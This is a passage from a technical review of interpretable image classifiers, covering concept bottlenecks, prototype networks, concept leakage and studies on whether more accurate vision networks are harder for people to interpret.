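However, the gains are largest where the ordinary networks did badly. They average 7.6 points on cars and 4.5 on birds, but only about 1 on pets and dogs and 0.4 on flowers. The ordinary networks probably could have done better. On birds, the smallest ConvNeXt scored 84.2%, higher than the two larger versions (81.7% and 82.1%). On cars, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 71.9%, but Norrenbrock and colleagues got 92.1% from theirs, more than OPAL achieved on cars with any backbone. Carretero and colleagues trained all their networks for 30 epochs at one fixed learning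 rate, and these settings may suit OPAL better.

Most of the gain may also have little to do with interpretability. One experiment kept the fixed targets but removed the competition between slots and averaged over all positions instead of taking the highest share, so each slot was no longer tied to one place in the picture.

| Version, with ConvNeXt-Tiny | Average accuracy on the five collections |
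|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.8% |
| Fixed targets only | 90.1% |
| Full OPAL | 90.3% |

The fixed targets alone account for 1.3 of the 1.6 points gained here. The ordinary counterpart should include them, since a developer who doesn't care about explanations could use them too. OPAL gains about 0.3 points over that counterpart. This is still a good result, because locating the evidence doesn't reduce accuracy on these collections.

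OPAL's advantage disappears on ImageNet, where it scores 76.1% and its ordinary counterpart 76.7%. Both scores are well below the 82.1% reported for the original ConvNeXt-Tiny in 2022, OPAL's by about 6 points. Carretero and colleagues started from a version of ConvNeXt-Tiny already trained on ImageNet, so their additional training seems to have made it worse.

### Concept bottlenecks

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave concept bottleneck models their name in 2020. One part of their classifier learns concepts such as wing colour from pictures that people have labelled, and a second part picks the species from those concepts. A user who sees a wrong concept score can correct it and get a new answer. On the CUB bird dataset, the classifier was about 80% accurate when they trained both parts together and about 76% accurate when they trained them separately, compared with 82% to 83% for an ordinary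 network.

Labelling concepts by hand is slow, so newer versions have a language model suggest them and use CLIP to score them. In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025) let the language model revise its list. It removes concepts that contribute to no class or duplicate another concept, and adds new ones for classes that the list doesn't distinguish. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the final list had nine concepts.

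Jiang and colleagues tested their classifier on six image datasets, not including ImageNet. On average, it scored 3.45 points lower than a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's features. This is the right comparison because both classifiers use the same backbone and differ in whether the features pass through named concepts. An earlier "label-free" bottleneck, which needs no concept labels from people, scored on average another 1.4 points lower, despite using many more concepts.

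### The results side by side

The table shows top-1 accuracy unless otherwise noted. Each interpretable model is compared with the ordinary counterpart used in the same study, except BagNet, which is compared with a standard ResNet-50.

| Classifier | Year | Pictures | Interpretable | Ordinary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree on average colour | 2023 | Bananas | 97.2% | 99.7% | −2.5 |
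| Sparse last layer, about 5 features per class | 2021 | ImageNet | 58.0% | 76.1% | −18.1 |
| QPM | 2025 | ImageNet | 74.2% | 76.1% | −1.9 |
| CHiQPM | 2025 | ImageNet | 75.3% | 76.1% | −0.8 |
| CHiQPM | 2025 | CUB | 85.3% | 86.6% | −1.3 |
| BagNet (top-5) | 2019 | ImageNet | 87.6% | about 93% | about −5 |
| B-cos | 2022 | ImageNet | | | described as similar |
| ProtoPNet | 2019 | CUB | 79.2% | 84.2% | −5.0 |
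| OPAL | 2026 | CUB | 85.6% | 84.2% | +1.4 |
| OPAL | 2026 | ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7% | −0.6 |
| Concept bottleneck, parts trained together | 2020 | CUB | about 80% | 82% to 83% | 2 to 3 points lower |
| Concept bottleneck by Jiang and colleagues | 2025 | Six collections | | | −3.45 on average |

The losses have become smaller over time, and on ImageNet the best recent designs lose less than a point compared with their own counterparts. But CHiQPM and OPAL, which have the smallest losses, were not tested on people. Wong and colleagues did test their method on people, but it loses the most accuracy when it uses only five features per class. With more features it loses less, but people have longer sums to read. Other researchers have tested BagNet and ProtoPNet on people, with poor results. So none of these methods has been shown both to lose little accuracy on ImageNet and to produce a classifier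 that people can predict.

### The distance to the best ImageNet classifier

Comparing classifiers with the same backbone measures how much accuracy the interpretability restriction removes, but not how much a developer gives up by choosing an interpretable classifier over the most accurate one available. CoCa, a much larger Google network pretrained on billions of captioned pictures, reached 91.0% accuracy on ImageNet in 2022, so the best accuracy today is at least that high.

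| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Lead over CHiQPM |
|---|---|---|
| CHiQPM with ResNet-50 | 75.3% | |
| Its ordinary counterpart | 76.1% | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe | about 81% | about 5.5 |
| CoCa | 91.0% | 15.7 |

CHiQPM's accuracy gap to its counterpart with the same backbone is therefore only about a twentieth of its gap to CoCa. It makes 3% more errors than the counterpart and 2.7 times as many as CoCa.

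Most of the 15.7-point gap comes from CoCa's size and training data, not from interpretability. Using sums of five features with a network like CoCa might reduce accuracy as little as it does with ResNet-50, or it might reduce it more if CoCa's advantage depends on many weak cues that don't fit into 50 features. Norrenbrock and colleagues' ImageNet results are for ResNet-50, so they can't show which is true. Until somebody tries this with a network like CoCa, a developer who needs the highest accuracy has to accept a network that isn't interpretable by design.

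### Concept scores that carry other information

Even a small loss of accuracy isn't worth accepting if the interpretable classifier only looks understandable. The main worry with concept bottlenecks is leakage, where a concept's score contains information about something other than the concept.

Suppose a network scores "white petals" at 0.92 for daisies and 0.88 for white anemones. A reader concludes from the high scores that both flowers have white petals. But the last layer can use the small difference between the scores to tell the flowers apart, even though the concept doesn't distinguish them. Training both parts together encourages this because it rewards any score that helps predict the class. Some of the accuracy that Koh and colleagues gained by training the parts together may therefore come from leakage.

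One repair is to round every score to yes or no, which removes the hidden differences but also removes real uncertainty about concepts that are hard to see. Rounding also requires enough concepts to tell the classes apart. Because *k* yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^*k* classes, the 200 species in CUB need at least eight concepts. Another repair is to train the concept part first and freeze it, but this lowers accuracy and can still allow some leakage.

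A tester can check for leakage by swapping scores between pictures, much as in causal scrubbing. For example, the tester can replace a daisy's "white petals" score with that of another picture that also shows white petals, such as an anemone, and keep the other concept scores the same. If the score contains only information about white petals, the classifier's answer should rarely change.

### Why 512 random words work

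Leakage can be so complete that the concepts' names don't matter. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the concepts with 512 random words, the classifier still achieved strong accuracy.

The explanation is simple algebra. The version of CLIP they used describes every picture with 512 numbers and every word with another 512. The score of a word is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. Suppose there were only two numbers per picture, *a* for petals and *b* for grass, and that CLIP describes the word "spanner" as (1, 1) and the word "Tuesday" as (1, −1). The scores are then

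spanner = *a* + *b*

Tuesday = *a* − *b*

Half the score for "spanner" plus half the score for "Tuesday" equals *a*, CLIP's number for petals. The last layer can therefore recover that number exactly, although neither word has anything to do with flowers. With 512 words whose descriptions are sufficiently different, it can recover all 512 of CLIP's numbers in the same way. The bottleneck then doesn't restrict the classifier, which can match any linear classifier trained on CLIP's features.

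This also applies to sensible concepts. LaBo, a bottleneck described by Jiang and colleagues, uses 10,000 concepts for the birds in CUB. A list that long can pass on everything in CLIP's description of a picture, so LaBo's accuracy is not evidence that the concepts matter. Another bottleneck, LM4CV, has competitive accuracy on the same birds with only 32 concepts, which can pass on much less of that description.

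To fix this, a developer should use far fewer concepts than CLIP has numbers, and report the accuracy with the same number of random words as a control. If 32 real concepts scored 70% and 32 random words scored 60%, only 10 points could be due to the choice of concepts. Limiting how many concepts count towards each class also helps, because recovering *a* from a list of hundreds of words usually takes many of them at once.

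Jiang and colleagues' own classifier uses relatively few concepts, but it leaks class information in a different way. It scores every concept separately for each class, and the text it gives to CLIP includes both the class name and the concept. For the daisy class, CLIP compares the picture with something like "daisy, white petals". CLIP may give a high score because it recognises a daisy, whether or not it detects the petals. To measure this effect, a tester could keep the class names and replace the concepts with random words.

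They also have GPT-4o check every pair of concept and class, and block a concept from counting in favour of a class it can't apply to. The next table shows how much this reduces accuracy. The interpretability score comes from another language model, GPT-4-turbo, which answers ten multiple-choice questions per class about whether the concepts are true of the class and whether they identify it.

| Pictures | Accuracy with block | Accuracy without | Interpretability with block | Interpretability without |
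|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.6% | 77.0% | 79% | 40% |
| Flowers | 89.5% | 89.6% | 82% | 36% |
| Pets | 89.6% | 89.9% | 69% | 39% |

Blocking false concepts lowers accuracy by 0.1 to 2.3 points, which seems worthwhile to remove obvious nonsense from the explanations. But the questions test whether a list of concepts describes the class well. "White petals" is true of daisies even if CLIP's score for it depends on the lawn. One language model also removes the concepts that look false before a similar model grades the rest, so we should expect a higher grade. The result shows that the explanations became more plausible, but gives little evidence about whether they became more faithful.

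### Prototypes that people see differently

A prototype classifier uses the network's own measure of similarity to decide whether one region looks like another. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that this measure can differ sharply from what people see. By making small, deliberate changes to a picture, they could cause ProtoPNet to produce matches that make no sense to a viewer. Even ordinary JPEG compression, which people hardly notice, could have this effect. The *HIVE* experiments also found a gap between people's similarity judgements and the classifiers'.

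Several newer designs try to make prototypes more reliable. PIP-Net first trains its prototypes, without class labels, to represent consistent object parts. LucidPPN separates colour from features such as shape, and uses another network to find the parts. OPAL relies on the competition between slots. Carretero and colleagues compare these designs on CUB with two measures, each scored up to 100. Consistency measures whether a prototype keeps landing on the same body part in different pictures of its class. Stability measures whether it stays on that part after random noise is added to the picture. Failing the stability test is close to the weakness that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

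| Classifier | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 81.5% | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 85.6% | 50.5 | 75.9 |

All three newer designs beat ProtoPNet on every measure, so in this case accuracy and explanations improved together. But none is best on all of them. LucidPPN is by far the most consistent, but it is 2.7 points less accurate than the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny. OPAL is more accurate than the ordinary network but has a consistency of only about 50.

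These measures also don't test whether people understand the matches. As with saliency maps, a viewer may see that a prototype always matches the wing without knowing whether the match depends on the colour, the pattern or the outline. A better test would be to show people a prototype and two new image regions, and ask which region the classifier rates as more similar to the prototype. Half of the images could be compressed copies, to check whether people can predict the failures that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

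## Whether more accurate networks are harder to explain

Most developers use networks that were not designed to be interpretable. If the more accurate of these networks are also harder to explain, developers who choose one for its accuracy give up some explainability. Researchers have tested this by comparing the accuracy of existing networks with some measure of their interpretability. Some found that more accurate networks are more interpretable, some found that they are less interpretable, and others found no relation.

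### How to compare existing networks

The tester chooses a set of networks, scores each one for accuracy and interpretability, and calculates the correlation between the two scores. Each network counts as one data point, no matter how many people or pictures went into its score. With seven networks, the correlation must be stronger than about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With nine it must be stronger than 0.67, and with 835 a correlation of 0.07 is enough.

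More accurate networks usually also differ from less accurate ones in architecture, size and training data, and any of these could affect interpretability. Here is an invented example with three networks of an older architecture and three of a newer one.

| Architecture | Accuracy of its three networks | Interpretability scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 70%, 72%, 74% | 76, 78, 80 |
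| Newer | 80%, 82%, 84% | 66, 68, 70 |

Within each architecture, the more accurate networks are also more interpretable, with a correlation of 1. Across all six networks, the correlation is −0.81, because the newer architecture is more accurate and less interpretable. The negative correlation matters to a developer choosing between the two architectures, but it doesn't show that raising a network's accuracy makes it harder to explain.

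One control is to compare networks that differ in only one respect, such as two copies of the same architecture trained on different pictures. Another is to follow one network through its training, which keeps the architecture, size and data fixed while accuracy rises.

### Counting units that match a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared networks by how many named concepts their units detect. They collected pictures in which people had outlined more than 1,000 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. They scored the overlap between each unit and each concept as described earlier for petals, counting only the places where the unit's response was in its top 0.5%. A unit counted as a detector of a concept if its score for that concept was above 4%. A network's score was the number of distinct concepts that the units in its last convolutional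 layer detected.

ResNet detected the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet (the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition). Bau and colleagues concluded that deeper architectures seem to allow greater interpretability. But the order changes when concepts are counted per unit. VGG comes first by that measure in an extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). A network that detects 150 concepts with 2,048 units has a higher total than one that detects 60 with 256, but a lower ratio (7% against 23%). The extended version acknowledges that the total may favour large networks. When Bau and colleagues tripled the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, it detected many more concepts, although its accuracy fell by half a point.

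They also tested how well each network's features worked for a new task, recognising actions in photographs. Networks with more object detectors did better. However, networks trained with labels and those trained without them formed separate clusters, so the correlation may only reflect the difference between these groups.

Another of their experiments shows that a network can be just as accurate with far fewer units that match a concept. When they replaced the 256 units in one layer of AlexNet with 256 random mixtures of them, the number of concepts detected fell by 80%. The mixtures contain the same information as the original units, so the next layer can undo the mixing and the network's answers stay the same. The experiment also reveals a weakness in the measure, since someone who knew how the units had been mixed could recover all the original detectors.

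### Testing people on nine networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people understand a unit, which matching it to a list of concepts doesn't show. They used a task that Borowski and colleagues had developed, in which people predict which of two photographs excites the unit more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks.

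The networks allow several controlled comparisons. They range in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. One ResNet-50 was trained on about a million ImageNet pictures and another on 400 million captioned pictures, and two vision transformers differ in a similar way. A third ResNet-50 was trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input.

None of these differences clearly helped. When people learned from photographs, they chose correctly about 80% of the time for all the networks, and most differences in score between networks were not significant. No newer network scored higher than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored lower. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% but had no visible relation to these scores. When people learned from feature visualisations instead, scores seemed to fall as ImageNet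 accuracy rose.

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network that Olah's team spent years studying. If it is unusually easy to interpret, the same effort on a newer network may not produce similar results. But GoogLeNet's lead could have other causes. Zimmermann and colleagues took its units only from the last layers of its building blocks, whereas for other convolutional networks they also used normalisation layers, which later turned out to score lower. The usual settings for feature visualisation were also developed mainly on GoogLeNet, although the team tried to adjust them fairly for each network.

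The 80% also overstates how well people understand any of these networks, because the task used only the most extreme photographs. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile, scores dropped sharply, and people shown feature visualisations did little better than guessing.

### Scoring 835 networks without people

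Nine networks are too few to detect a moderate correlation. If the true correlation were −0.55, a study of nine would miss it about two times in three. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program to test far more networks.

The program does the same task using an existing measure of how similar two pictures look to people. Suppose one test photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the pictures that activate a unit and 0.2 to those that don't, a difference of 0.4. The other photograph's similarities are 0.3 and 0.4, a difference of −0.1. The first photograph is the more likely choice because its difference is larger, and the program converts the gap between the two differences into a probability of choosing correctly. The average probability over 20 such tasks is the unit's Machine Interpretability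 Score.

Across the networks from the 2023 study, the score's correlation with human scores was 0.98. Across individual units it was 0.80, and the researchers estimated that noise in the human data limited it to at most 0.82. They also used the program to predict which untested units in two networks would be easiest and hardest, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. GoogLeNet came first again. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5 to −0.6, so accuracy accounts for little more than a quarter of the variation. That variation is small, since the networks' average scores all lie between about 0.80 and 0.91. Most of it comes from each network's worst units, as the best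 units score about equally well in every network.

The 835 networks also differ in architecture and training data, so the correlation could have the same cause as the one in the invented example. For instance, Zimmermann and colleagues found that normalisation layers score lower than convolutional layers and that wider layers score higher.

But they also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training images. Its interpretability score rose steeply during the first pass, to about 0.93, and then declined while accuracy kept improving. The architecture and data stayed the same, so they can't explain the decline. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as blue areas that make "fish" more likely, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise. This is the best evidence that greater accuracy can make units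 harder to interpret, though it comes from one training run of one network.

### Looking where people look

A network may be easier to explain if it relies on the same parts of a picture as people do. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) tested whether more accurate networks are more like people in the parts they rely on. They used maps of nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures from an online game in which players reveal the parts their partner needs to recognise a picture. For 84 networks, they computed the rank correlation between these maps and saliency maps based on plain gradients, then divided it by 0.66, the correlation between different groups of people.

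DenseNet121, the network most similar to the human maps, scored only 38%, an actual correlation of about 0.25. Similarity declined among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt, the most accurate (85.8%), scored 22%, no more than BagNet, whose accuracy was 63%. Half of the 84 networks did no better than the average of all the human maps, a fixed map that mostly marks the centre of the picture. The decline also appeared with a smaller set of human maps and in an experiment that compared how quickly people and networks recognise animals as more of the important pixels become visible.

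Fel and colleagues showed that this decline can be avoided. They trained networks with an added penalty for differences between the networks' gradient maps and the human maps. In a vision transformer, similarity rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. Two convolutional networks also improved on both measures, and a third produced maps much more similar to the human ones with almost no change in accuracy.

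It is less clear how much of the gain in accuracy comes from the human maps. The researchers checked that their training settings without the penalty gave the usual accuracy for two of the convolutional networks, but they don't report this check for the transformer. Part of the rise in similarity is also expected, because the penalty rewards the same kind of map that the test uses. When they measured the transformer's attention instead of its gradients, the correlation with the human maps hardly changed (0.39 before retraining and 0.38 after). The animal experiment is stronger evidence of a real change, because the retrained transformer also became more like people there without being trained to.

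Jia, Frank and colleagues at the University of Waikato found the opposite relation between accuracy and agreement with human maps. In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, they compared seven networks on CUB and on 534 photographs of landscapes with or without kahikatea, a conifer native to New Zealand. They scored four kinds of saliency map by how well they separated the bird or tree from the background, as marked by a box around the bird or an expert's outline of the trees. All eight correlations between accuracy and this score were positive, from 0.52 to 0.79.

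With only seven networks, just one of the eight correlations is statistically significant. On CUB, the result depends almost entirely on AlexNet, which got 49.5% of the birds right while the others got 61% to 77%. Recalculating from the published scores without AlexNet gives correlations of −0.03, 0.13, −0.52 and 0.15. On the trees, the best and worst networks differ by only 6 of the 108 test pictures. The training runs are better evidence. As accuracy improved during training, the maps matched the bird or tree better in all seven networks and on both collections.

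The two studies may not conflict. Jia and colleagues tested architectures from AlexNet to DenseNet, while the decline that Fel and colleagues report begins after DenseNet121. Networks may first become more accurate by learning to use the object itself, and later by also using cues that people ignore. Fel and colleagues think the later gains may come partly from shortcuts in ImageNet, such as backgrounds that hint at the correct label.

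Both studies also rely on saliency maps. The tests on cartoon birds showed that the faithfulness of these maps varies between architectures, so a poor match may come from the map rather than the network.

### Large transformers and vision-language models

Studies of newer and larger networks show no clearer pattern. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested people on features of six vision transformers. CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP were trained on very large collections without class labels. They were more accurate on ImageNet than transformers of similar size trained with labels, but less interpretable. Yet the paper finds no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on ImageNet or on two other tasks. With six networks, only a rank correlation of about 0.89 or more would be significant, so this is weak evidence that interpretability and performance are unrelated.

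The differences among the large models suggest that accuracy isn't the main cause. DINOv2 and SigLIP are about as accurate as CLIP but score roughly 8 points lower on one of the paper's two measures of interpretability. Accuracy was a weaker predictor than whether a feature responds in a small area of the picture, which gives people something definite to look at. The 2023 study of nine networks looked for a similar effect in single units but found no reliable one.

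*LatentLens* (2026) examines vision-language models, which turn a picture into a series of "visual tokens" and pass them to a language model. It measures what share of the tokens can be interpreted with its method.

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 86% (7 billion parameters) | 78% (72 billion) |
| Qwen-VL and LLaVA | 55% to 62% (7 billion) | 33% to 35% (32 and 34 billion) |

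In each family the larger model scores lower, but the largest model still scores higher than the small ones from the other families, so comparing models without regard to family would hide the decline within each family. The larger Qwen and LLaVA models are also newer versions, so size isn't the only difference. The method may also suit Molmo better, since the paper notes that Molmo is closest to the models used in its controlled experiments. The paper doesn't compare these scores with accuracy, so they show at most that larger models can be harder to interpret.

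### Why the answers differ

| Study | Networks | What the score measures | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | 4 main architectures | Concepts that single units detect | Higher in deeper networks, but not per unit |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | 9 | How well people predict units | None with photographs, perhaps negative with visualisations |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024 | 835 | How well a program predicts units | Negative |
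| Fel and colleagues | 84 | Match between gradient maps and human maps | Negative beyond DenseNet121 |
| Jia and colleagues | 7 | Match between saliency maps and the object | Positive |
| *Capability ≠ Interpretability* | 6 | How well people interpret transformer features | None found |

These results are compatible. During training, a network might replace a detector for green areas with one for a particular arrangement of petals. This change would lower the Machine Interpretability Score, because the network's units would be harder to describe, and raise Jia and colleagues' score, because its saliency maps would match the flower better.

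None of the scores measures how well anyone understands a whole network. People might correctly predict how each of 2,000 units responds and still have no idea what answer the units produce together. If somebody mixed the units of a daisy classifier at random, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet, hardly any unit would match a concept. But a person who had learned that the network identifies daisies by white petals around a yellow disc would predict its answers just as well as before. Knowing which part of an image a network uses also doesn't reveal what it responds to there, as with the foxes.

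A more direct study, which nobody seems to have run, would take networks of one architecture at different levels of accuracy and measure how much an explanation helps people predict each network's answers. It would need about 24 networks to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.55, or more if each network's score is noisy. Colin and colleagues paid roughly $50 per group, and at that rate 24 networks with two groups each would cost about $2,400 for one pair of classes.
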